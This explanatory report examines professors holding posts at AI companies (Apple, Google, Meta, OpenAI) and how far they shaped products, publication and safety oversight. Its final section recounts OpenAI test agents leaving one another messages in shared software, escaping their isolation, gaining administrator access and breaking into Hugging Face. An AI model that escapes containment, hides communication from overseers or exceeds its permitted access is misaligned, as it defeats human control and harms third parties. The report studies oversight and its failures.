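The participants knew which version was new and who had made it, and they always tried it second, so politeness and practice may have raised the ratings. The reported p-value, below 0.00004, also overstates the certainty. With nine independent participants, this test cannot give a value below about 0.004, so the calculation must treat each person's ratings of different apps as independent. But some of the apps had been unusable before, and politeness alone seems unlikely to explain how someone could now play a game.

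The feature had limits. In a reading app, it made a book's text available but not the gesture for turning the page, because nothing on the screen indicated it. In a social media app that already worked well with VoiceOver, it slowed one participant down by reading out details such as the number of likes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers who understand their users still create the most accessible apps.

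Apple released Screen Recognition in iOS 14 in September 2020 as an optional feature for VoiceOver users. The apps in the study were current in August, so Apple had probably decided to release it before seeing these ratings.

### Which parts came from Bigham

Bigham is the last of the paper's 12 authors, often a senior researcher's place. All 12 gave Apple as their only affiliation, so Yue's method would not have counted the paper as a dual-role researcher's work. Carnegie Mellon University describes Bigham as an associate professor and the head of a machine learning group at Apple, and adds that another author, Jason Wu, was his doctoral student. The me.sh profile *Jeffrey Bigham*, which is not a very strong source, dates the Apple post to July 2018.

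Many of the ideas in the feature have a traceable origin:

| Part of Screen Recognition | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Recognising controls from pixels | A screen reader for Windows 3.1, which recognised icons that users had labelled, and later academic systems |
| Repairing software without its developer's help | Academic and industry projects in which people added missing descriptions to websites and apps |
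| Predicting whether an icon is a button | Research led by Amanda Swearngin, another of the 12 authors |
| Reading text, naming icons and describing pictures | Software that Apple had already built for iOS |
| Putting elements in a sensible order | A method for finding the reading order of scanned documents |

Bigham's academic work is closest to the second row. According to make4all's undated profile, *Jeff Bigham*, his projects included crowdsourcing accessibility improvements to existing web content and VizWiz, which let blind people photograph something and ask remote workers a question about it. He also planned to replace some of the workers in such systems with automation. Screen Recognition follows the same plan, since people labelled the screens once and a model then took over the labelling.

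Given the resemblance, Bigham probably influenced the project, but he was not the only academic source. Swearngin brought her own research on which elements look tappable. The first author, Xiaoyi Zhang, had worked on repairing inaccessible phone apps as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Both were full-time researchers at Apple, so the company got much of the relevant academic knowledge through ordinary hiring.

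Apple also cared about blind users before Bigham arrived. Some participants in the study had used VoiceOver for 11 years, and the company already employed blind engineers and accessibility specialists. It might well have built something like Screen Recognition without him, perhaps later. Still, this is a stronger case than the Amazon scholars, because Bigham is a named author of the research behind a specific feature and that feature matches his earlier academic work.

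Bigham's two posts also brought other people into contact with Apple. According to TWIML AI's *Cynthia Bennet*, Cynthia Bennett was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon and a researcher at Apple under his supervision. She works on disability studies and tries to base her research on the experience of disabled people. *Screen Recognition* acknowledges her contributions. A professor who brings in such a researcher may change a company's research more than by working there an extra day a week.

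Wu, Krosnick and colleagues continued the work on reading screens in *Never-ending Learning of User Interfaces*, a collaboration between Apple and Carnegie Mellon. They tried to reduce the need for human labels, which are expensive and often wrong about whether an element responds to a tap. Their software learns by exploring apps and interacting with them.

In May 2025 Apple announced Accessibility Nutrition Labels, which show in the App Store whether an app supports features such as VoiceOver. The labels address the 2021 problem by giving developers a reason to write the descriptions themselves. There is no public sign that Bigham was involved. He still held both posts in spring 2026, when he gave a talk at Virginia Tech on how far AI had solved the classic problems of accessibility and what new ones had appeared.

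### Google's handbook came before the Harvard posts

In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced the People + AI Research group in July 2017, when both were full-time scientists at Google. They wanted to build AI "with people in mind at the start of the process" and already planned to publish guidelines for designing AI interfaces. Two visiting professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT, were working with the group, but on education and science.

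The guidelines became Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook*, published on 8 May 2019 and updated on 18 May 2021. Wattenberg was due to start at Harvard in autumn 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, according to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*. Both editions came before the joint appointments, so the appointments cannot have caused them. Academic values may have reached the Guidebook through both founders' doctoral training and the academic research it drew on, but a company can hire people with doctorates and use academic research without sharing an employee with a university.

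The two founders planned to give up daily management of the group but continue to provide strategic direction. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Dixon and Terry, 2023) shows that other people were leading it by May 2023. In 2024 Google presented advice on generative AI from a "recently updated" Guidebook in a conference session, *People-centered AI*. The update fell within the period of the joint appointments, but no public account connects it to either professor. Google Design names Jess Holbrook, a lead in the group, as one of the Guidebook's original creators, so the founders did not create even the first edition alone.

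Google would also have had reason to publish such guidance without them. Microsoft published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction in the same month, after reviewing 168 candidates from companies, public articles and academic papers. Apple also published its own. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) notes that only Microsoft explained how it had developed and tested its guidelines.

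### How product teams use the Guidebook

The first edition of the PAIR Guidebook has six chapters that follow a product's development from identifying users' needs to handling the AI's mistakes. Google PAIR wrote it for product managers and user experience designers. Later material adds short patterns with examples. One pattern, described in Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, advises teams to check whether a product needs AI. A film recommender probably does, but a fixed rule may be better if users need predictable results or would rather do the task themselves.

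*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews at 14 organisations with 31 designers, design researchers and product managers, 16 of whom worked at Google. All had used the Guidebook, so the study cannot show how many people ignore it. Nur Yildirim was a Carnegie Mellon researcher on an internship at Google. Viégas and Wattenberg were co-authors, and Google's lawyers took part in approving the manuscript. The two authors who had helped develop industry guidelines did not conduct the interviews, which gives some protection against interviewees giving polite answers.

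The participants used the Guidebook for more than designing screens. Some taught themselves from it, and one gave a talk based on it to between 60 and 80 colleagues. Eleven of the 23 teams had written internal guidance, using the Guidebook as a benchmark. Others cited it in arguments with engineers, who took a recommendation more seriously if it came from a published source and not just from a designer. Citing it gives staff with little authority a little more influence, which the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study badly needed.

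Talking to users sometimes showed that a team's work was unnecessary. One product manager described a data science team that had to predict when a search would finish loading all its results. The team then learned from users that they cared only about the first three. Several others recalled projects that failed because nobody had asked early enough whether users wanted the feature.

Most participants recalled using the guidance to influence product decisions. One team, for example, gave users more explanations, feedback and control. But several found it hard to measure what the guidance had achieved. They mostly looked at adoption, satisfaction and how quickly people completed a task, all of which can improve for reasons unrelated to the guidance.

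The Guidebook was also less helpful on the earliest decisions, such as which problem to solve. One designer doubted that machine learning should be used for everything, but many of the projects they joined were already "pre-baked with machine learning", and they rarely got to ask whether it was needed. The Guidebook includes a pattern for checking whether AI adds value, but it was not much use to someone who joined after managers had decided to use AI.

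### A feature and a handbook compared

Screen Recognition works the same way on every supported phone once the user switches it on. App developers do not have to agree with its purpose, read a chapter of guidance or find time before a launch. This is a large advantage, because the feature exists to help where many developers had not followed accessibility guidance. A professor who helps build a feature like this has to persuade one company once, while a handbook's influence depends on thousands of separate decisions by product teams.

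A handbook can reach a wider range of products, though. Yildirim and colleagues interviewed teams working on medical diagnosis, fraud detection, speech recognition and much else, some of them at small companies that could not have built the research group behind Screen Recognition. A handbook can also change what a company decides to make, whereas Screen Recognition repairs apps that others have already designed badly. Even if it helps only a small share of readers avoid building something useless or harmful, the total effect could be large, but nobody has measured it.

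The effects of a feature are also easier to check than those of guidance. A blind person can turn on Screen Recognition in an inaccessible app and see whether it helps, without Apple's permission, but an outsider who finds a clear explanation in a Google product cannot tell whether the team read the Guidebook, copied a competitor or had a good designer. This makes a professor's influence on a feature easier to document than an equally large influence on guidance, so the documented cases probably overrepresent features.

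### Does human-centred design spread because it sells?

Design may reach products more easily than ethics does because products that are easier to use attract more customers. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) provides some evidence for this. It reports experiments on Microsoft's 18 guidelines in which 1,043 people each read descriptions of two products, one that followed a particular guideline and one that violated it. In the 16 experiments that worked, people generally thought the product that followed the guideline would be more useful. They did not buy anything, so this is evidence of appeal more than of sales.

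Product teams also asked for a business case. A design researcher who wanted to add explanations to a product told Yildirim and colleagues that the only resistance came from coworkers who asked whether explanations belonged in the first version. The design team won the argument by testing a few concepts with users. A fairness specialist could run a similar test, but the people a system treats unfairly may be a small group of users, or not users at all, such as job applicants rejected by AI software that an employer bought.

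Teams referred most to the Guidebook's chapter on explanations and trust, which affect whether people adopt a product, and least to its chapter on collecting data, which includes advice on bias. Google's name was on both chapters, so the name alone would not explain the difference. The difference may owe as much to the participants' jobs as to concern for sales, because most of them worked with models that someone else had already trained and had little use for advice on data. Yildirim and colleagues also found the advice on fairness in such guidelines vague.

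Accessibility is harder to explain by sales alone. Blind people are a small share of iPhone buyers, and Apple spent a lot of labour on Screen Recognition, a feature that most customers will never notice. It may have wanted a good reputation, and a model that can identify what is on a screen has other uses, such as automating tasks on a phone. Since June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has also given companies a legal reason to make smartphones and many digital services accessible, but Apple released Screen Recognition nearly five years earlier. Accessibility is also a matter of fairness to disabled people, so the feature could count as a success for ethics as much as for design.

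A better explanation may be that Screen Recognition helps the people who switch it on and changes nothing for other customers. OpenAI's unreleased watermark, by contrast, would have marked a user's text mainly for the benefit of teachers and other readers. On this view, companies readily accept an academic's idea when it helps some users without annoying others, even if it brings in little money, and resist when it protects outsiders but disadvantages a customer.

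Good design can also conflict with revenue. Research cited by Cao and colleagues points out that the people who use business software often don't choose it. A hospital, for example, may buy a system that its nurses dislike. Some companies also earn more from designs that work against their users, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. A professor could draw on human-centred design to argue for both clearer explanations and a one-click cancellation button. If product teams accepted the explanations but refused the button, the likely reason would be sales, since both requests would come from the same person and the same discipline.

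## Open publication at Facebook's AI laboratory, 2013 to 2025

Open publication is an academic value that a company can adopt without changing any of its products. Facebook adopted it after December 2013, when it hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a professor at New York University (NYU), to found an AI laboratory. For about a decade the laboratory, FAIR, published most of its research, and many of its senior people kept their university posts. In 2025 the company, by then renamed Meta, tightened its control over FAIR's papers, and LeCun left. There are few other cases in which a company adopted an academic value that later came under pressure there.

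### The terms LeCun got

LeCun turned Facebook down at first. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he recalled telling the company that he saw himself as an academic in the long term. He then told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he would not leave NYU or New York. Facebook accepted both conditions. LeCun gave up running the university's data science centre but kept his teaching, students and postdoctoral researchers. By 2018 he was spending 80% of his time at Facebook, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*.

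He told The Next Web (2020) that he also had "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the laboratory, and he made open research the centre of his plans. By 2020 FAIR was publishing almost all of its work and releasing most of its code, data and tools. This is an unusually clear case of a professor's principles shaping a company's research. Facebook wanted him in particular, and he already had a job he liked, so he could insist on working in an academic way.

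LeCun may have learned that way of working partly at AT&T's research laboratory, which also published widely and where he had earlier run a department. Facebook might also have had to allow publication whoever it hired. LeCun called intellectual impact on the community a scientist's "currency", and academics who stop publishing soon lose that impact. But Apple employed AI researchers and, according to Yue, typically didn't let them publish, so Facebook did have a choice.

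LeCun expected to divide his research between the two jobs. At NYU he planned to work more on principles and less on applications, and he had told Facebook that he could not do some of his work, such as robotics, in industry. Dividing research this way makes it hard to tell from Yue's data whether companies change what professors study.

Other professors got similar terms. In a July 2018 post for Facebook, LeCun named eight people with dual affiliations, including himself and Joelle Pineau, who stayed at McGill University while leading research at FAIR. Press reports that year named at least four more. FAIR later became more selective. In RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023), LeCun said that it took part-time professors only if they had tenure, and sometimes only for a few years. Dual affiliation also existed outside FAIR. Facebook (2021) described Shawndra Hill, a manager in its data science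 group who taught marketing part-time at Columbia.

### The 2018 dispute

In his July post, LeCun argued that dual affiliation let professors keep teaching, advising students and publishing while they worked at FAIR, where researchers controlled their own agenda. He compared the arrangement to how many professors of medicine, law and business work. Facebook was also giving millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money and more time with their students.

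The computer science professors Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros criticised the model in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", arguing that it harmed students and held back research and innovation. Other critics worried about what companies would choose to study. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University told Axios that an academic might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether people who post sad things use its product for longer. Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, said that a company's laboratory is "also accountable to the corporation" and suggested a 50/50 split instead of 80/20.

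Jitendra Malik, who worked mostly at Facebook but still advised students at Berkeley, told Axios that he felt he had done his share for academia. He said that researchers at FAIR chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company.

LeCun's argument about students is implausible, because a professor who moves from five days a week at the university to one can have more time for students only if raising money used to take more than four of the five days. A better defence is that some students could work with their advisers at the company. FAIR's Paris office, for example, increased its places for doctoral students from 15 to 40. But this helps only students whose research suits the company, and Patel and colleagues heard complaints from students whose research did not. Nobody seems to have compared how the students of dual-affiliated professors fared with how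 other students did.

LeCun also played down the risk to departments, telling GeekWire that Facebook hired only one or two people from each university. The 12 professors named in his post and the press fit this claim, with no more than two from any one university. However, Facebook could keep to this limit and still add to the problem that critics feared, because a department can lose many more people if several companies each take two. By January 2024, a quarter of the tenure-track professors in computer science at the University of Washington were in joint employment.

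The critics seem to have been wrong about research and innovation in the first few years, at least about the quantity. FAIR created PyTorch, a free toolkit that researchers everywhere use to build neural networks. heise's *FAIR* also credits the laboratory with the Llama language models, the computer vision model DINO, and V-JEPA, a model meant to understand the physical world without relying on language or labelled data. It is hard to say what the same professors would have done at their universities, where they would have had far less computing power but perhaps more reason to ask DeDeo's first question.

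Etzioni's remark matches later events better than LeCun's claim that researchers controlled their own agenda. But it took about seven years to come true, so a professor who joined in 2018 for "a few years" could have left before that freedom shrank.

### What openness gave science and Facebook

Much of Pineau's best-known work is on reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat an experiment and get the same result. She published a paper on the subject in 2018 and was reproducibility chair of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. The conference encouraged authors to submit their code and used her checklist, which covered details such as the number of times an experiment was run and the hardware used. Readers need to know the number of runs because someone who reports only the best of 20 can make an ordinary method look excellent.

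The checklist applied to university authors as well as company ones. Pineau, in her dual role, had helped to raise standards across the field, which is an achievement but differs from changing a company's products. She could probably have helped to raise those standards from McGill alone, although her position at Facebook may have made it easier to ask other companies' researchers for their code.

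The Next Web reported that openness also let Facebook influence what other researchers worked on, collaborate with universities and attract talent. Facebook benefits from PyTorch's openness too, because new employees who used it as students need less training and outsiders fix its faults for free. Facebook also depended heavily on AI by then. LeCun said in CNN Business' *Facebook's Top AI Scientist Says It's 'Dust' Without Deep Learning* (2018) that not much would be left of the company without it. In Yue's model, open research had a high value to both the company and science.

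Open publication also carried little risk for Facebook. LeCun described FAIR's work as long-term research that went beyond improving the company's products, and GeekWire noted that Facebook was more public about FAIR than about some other projects. Research on how a social network's products affect children can embarrass the company in a way that a paper on machine translation seldom does, and four Meta employees later accused the company of suppressing such research. Malik's claim about unflattering results may have been true of FAIR partly because FAIR produced few of them.

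FAIR's policy of open publication did not protect other academic values at Meta. The company broke up its responsible AI team in 2023, about two years before it tightened the rules for publishing FAIR's papers.

### The reversal in 2025

Meta released its language model Llama 4 in April 2025, and it did worse than the company had hoped. According to The Decoder, LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the published results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests. If one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 60 and 80, a company can advertise 80 on both, although neither version achieves that. Pineau's checklist was meant to expose this sort of practice. The practice became known almost immediately, probably in part because outsiders could download Llama 4 and test it themselves.

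Pineau announced her departure the same month. AP (2025) connected it with a time of intense competition in AI and, in a headline, called her the face of Meta's open-source approach. She wrote that she was making way for others to continue the work, but heise found no clear reason for her decision. No public evidence shows that openness was the reason she left.

In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025), LeCun now reported to Wang instead of the chief product officer. Meta's leaders were also reconsidering whether to share their models. Digital Watch's *Meta pursues two AI paths with internal tension* reports that a memo by Zuckerberg did not mention open source, and that executives had discussed using closed models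 from OpenAI or Anthropic instead of Llama.

That autumn, The Information reported that FAIR's papers would need an additional review before publication. Six people familiar with the matter said some researchers saw this as a new limit on their freedom. Meta had also been pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which could help competitors. A Meta spokesperson said the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts may be accurate, because a review can delay or weaken a paper without stopping it, as Google's reviews of sensitive papers showed.

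In September, LeCun told colleagues he might resign as FAIR's chief scientist, partly because of the review. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says he was also reacting to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of the superintelligence group. He had a deeper disagreement with Meta over large language models, on which the company was spending heavily. He had said publicly for years that they would never reason and plan as people do.

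Patel and colleagues had warned that people might not know whether a dual-role researcher was speaking for the company. There was little risk of that when LeCun spoke about language models. He could contradict Meta's roadmap in public and keep his job, which few full-time employees can do, but he did not change the roadmap.

On 22 October, Meta announced about 600 job cuts in AI, including some at FAIR, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun's Exit Deals a Blow to Meta's AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*. LeCun confirmed on 18 November that he was leaving to start a company (Fortune, 2025). Meta expected to work with the company but did not plan to invest in it. LeCun told the Financial Times, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." Former employees had already told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death". The job cuts fit that description, though people who have left a laboratory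 may be too pessimistic about it.

### Meta opens its models again

Meta's next family of models, Muse Spark, was closed at first. In August 2026, Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, so that anyone could download it. It has 30 billion parameters, runs on a good home computer and has a licence that allows almost any use, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). In an essay published with the model, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He also wanted the US to make open models easier to release so that it could compete with China, according to *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (Reuters, 2026).

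Meta still decided case by case whether to release a model's weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company released Muse Spark 1.3 in September but would not say whether it would release the weights. In October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and judged that it met the thresholds in the company's risk framework.

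Professors may have a different role in this version of openness. In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor of computer security, as a vice president of AI research. 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* ("Dawn Song, the leading figure in computer security, joins Meta") suggests that to keep releasing its models, Meta has to convince regulators that they resist misuse. No public account connects her to the October release.

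Releasing weights is also different from publishing research. A scientific paper is supposed to explain the method, but someone who downloads a model can run and adapt it without learning how the company trained it. A company can therefore release weights freely and still be secretive about its research. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open source, did not accept Llama as open source partly because Meta gave no information about the training data.

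Meta still publishes papers. Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) presents six papers that mathematicians wrote with the help of Muse Spark. These papers advertise the model and reveal little that a competitor could use to build one, so they are weak evidence about how freely Meta's AI researchers can publish. Meta does not seem to have published a written policy on which papers those researchers may release, or said whether the 2025 review is still in force.

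### Contracts, people or strategy

The order of events helps to separate the possible explanations:

| Period | Professors leading research | Meta's situation | What it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2024 | LeCun, later with Pineau | Needed to recruit researchers and build a reputation in AI | Most of FAIR's papers and code, and Llama's weights |
| 2025 | LeCun, and Pineau until spring | Behind its rivals in language models | Papers after an additional review |
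| August to October 2026 | Neither | Still catching up, and arguing for open American models | Weights of two Muse models, and papers on mathematics |

Company strategy explains the changes in Meta's openness better than LeCun's influence does. Meta tightened its review of papers while he was chief scientist and released two open models the year after he left, the reverse of what would be expected if openness had depended mainly on him. Zuckerberg's essay may express a sincere belief, but he also ran the company when it became more closed.

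LeCun still mattered. Meta has resumed releasing weights, but it may not have resumed the free publication of research that he introduced. Meta's interests may have determined whether it was open, but the professors had more say in what form that openness took. FAIR might also have lost its freedom sooner under someone with less standing.

As far as outsiders can tell, contracts did little to protect publication. LeCun told reporters that Facebook had an "advertised policy" of never using its patents to stop others from using its technology, but a company can withdraw a policy without asking its researchers. PyTorch is better protected because Meta transferred it in 2022 to a foundation that several companies support, so Meta can no longer close it alone.

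Many contracts for sponsored research let the sponsor read a paper in advance and delay it for a fixed time, for example 60 days, but not block it. A university could ask for a similar clause before it agrees to a joint appointment. Such a clause would have let a professor at FAIR publish despite a slow or hostile review. It would not have stopped Meta from cutting the laboratory's budget or moving its staff to product work, and it might not have covered colleagues without university posts.

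LeCun kept his professorship at NYU throughout, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists it alongside his new post as executive chairman of his start-up, AMI Labs. He could go on publishing no matter what Meta decided. His full-time colleagues at FAIR had the most to lose, because they had to find another job if they wanted the same freedom.

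## Professors as executives, safety overseers and in-house philosophers

Yann LeCun set the publication policy of Facebook's AI laboratory, but he could not stop Meta from tightening it about twelve years later. Other academics have held company posts with more formal power or posts devoted entirely to ethics. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was an executive at Google Cloud, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon chairs a committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and Henry Shevlin of Cambridge works as a philosopher at Google DeepMind.

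These posts differ in how much their holders can decide and how closely they work with the people who build the systems. A committee chair with a veto may not hear about a problem until weeks later, while a philosopher who works alongside the researchers may have no power to stop them.

### Fei-Fei Li and Project Maven

Li is best known for ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that helped start the current boom in AI. In January 2017 she took leave from Stanford to become chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations. That September, Google won work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Diane Greene ran Google Cloud, and it is not clear whether Li could have refused the contract.

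The New York Times published some of Li's emails about Maven in May 2018. She had suggested presenting the contract to the public as an ordinary cloud computing deal and told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She feared that journalists would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons and wanted to protect the positive image that she and Greene had been creating around "humanistic AI".

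Li told the newspaper that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought would weaponise AI. This is consistent with the emails if she accepted Google's position that its software only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. But in the published emails she discussed AI weapons as a risk to Google's reputation, not as a reason to turn the contract down. Those emails are a few messages from a longer discussion, chosen by whoever leaked them, and she may have raised ethical objections elsewhere.

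Google changed course after other people objected. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, some resigned, and academics elsewhere published an open letter supporting the employees. In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

Days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles. They set out seven aims, along with four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

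The principles seem to have affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have given up less than the contract's full value.

Li returned to Stanford in autumn 2018 and co-founded an institute for human-centred AI there. In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including the pledge on weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. By 2026, Google had made the Pentagon deal that led a DeepMind researcher to resign.

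The pledge lasted less than seven years. It was Google's own policy, so Google could withdraw it without anyone's permission, much as Meta did with open publication. Li's case also suggests that a senior title does little for academic principles unless the holder has authority over the decision and is willing to use it. On the public evidence, employees with no authority over Maven did more to end Google's part in it than Li, a professor near the top of the division.

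### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member (OpenAI, 2024). At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Kolter joined the board and the committee that August while heading a department at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that in September Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay launches.

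These powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion (KPBS, 2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to each of them in return for their not objecting.

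The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describe much the same arrangement:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and releases its models.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
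- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that very capable AI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

Both documents name Kolter as the first chair under the new structure. Under the California agreement, the committee will also have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract between the nonprofit and the company.

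On paper, this frees Kolter from having to show that caution would be profitable, an obstacle academics faced in most of the companies described so far. If a model seems dangerous, the committee can hold it back however much money the company loses.

The commitments also bind OpenAI more firmly than a company policy would. A California court can settle disputes over the agreement, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's written consent. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, although the agreement does not expressly let the attorney general block such a change.

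The committee's power depends largely on what counts as a safety issue. Kolter told the Associated Press that its concerns covered the whole range of safety and security issues in widely used AI, "not just" existential ones (Fortune, 2025). That could include a chatbot that harms its users' mental health. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the approval right, so it is hard to tell, for instance, whether the committee could have made the company release its text watermark.

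### How a board post differs from a job

As a director, Kolter oversees the company and does not work for its managers, so he does not have a joint appointment in the strict sense. Altman cannot give him a research project, move him to another team or ask him to withdraw a paper. Kolter's position on the nonprofit's board gives him a legal duty to its mission and to the public it is meant to benefit. An employee such as Li normally has to carry out the company's decisions or leave.

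A director is also further from the work. Kolter sees what the company's staff show the committee, and may not know what to ask about anything they leave out. The committee's members are part-time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that it had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

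When the campaigners wrote, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's. The undertakings required OpenAI to have a second director who served only the nonprofit by late October 2026. It seems to have met that condition on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano also joined the safety committee, and the announcement named Kolter as the committee's chair.

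Christiano is an unusually critical recruit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A commenter on another copy of the statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, took the appointment as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly. That conclusion seems premature, since Christiano publicly criticised OpenAI on the day he joined.

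### Two formal requests for delay

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerned the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

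This is better evidence of influence on a release than any of the earlier cases, because the company's own schedule is a good indication of what would have happened without the committee. If the committee formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, the company was presumably ready to release it sooner.

Even so, the public does not know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A three-day delay to finish a report would count the same as a three-month delay to fix a dangerous fault. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee at a trial where OpenAI had good reason to show that its nonprofit was in control.

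The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that barely affected the company. One would learn more from a case in which the committee stopped a model release that OpenAI's managers strongly wanted.

Counting formal requests may also understate the committee's influence. Suppose it reviews 20 models and asks for two delays. For the other 18, staff may have run extra tests because they knew the committee would ask about them. But an unused veto leaves no record of this effect, and staff might have run the same tests without a committee.

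None of this shows how much it mattered that Kolter is a professor, because the testimony concerns the committee as a whole. The other members, who have included a retired general and a technology executive, have the same legal powers. Kolter's knowledge of machine learning probably helps the committee notice weak tests. It may also help that he has a university post and so does not depend on OpenAI for a career.

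### The break-in at Hugging Face

The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they left one another messages in shared software and found a way online. About 1,200 agents communicated this way and around 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. Many were looking for solutions to their test tasks.

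OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which shows that its staff had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the incident in July did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the security test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
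| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared software, which had crashed | They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | They began stopping the tests, and linked them to the attack the next day |

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Stopping the tests on 27 June and keeping them stopped would probably have prevented this. The on-call staff could recommend that, and they had far less formal power than Kolter. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

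The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee also oversees model development, so it could have set stricter rules for internal tests, but only if it had known that the existing ones were too weak.

The committee's role after the incident is slightly better documented. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight and regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their impact. In the technical report, it described the committee's general role in reviewing the remedies but did not link the committee to any particular remedy.

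The company did take costly steps. It locked away the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it had paused training for two weeks, and that the new safeguards would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. The committee may have demanded these measures or merely approved the managers' proposals. OpenAI had many other reasons to act, including the embarrassment of having attacked another company.

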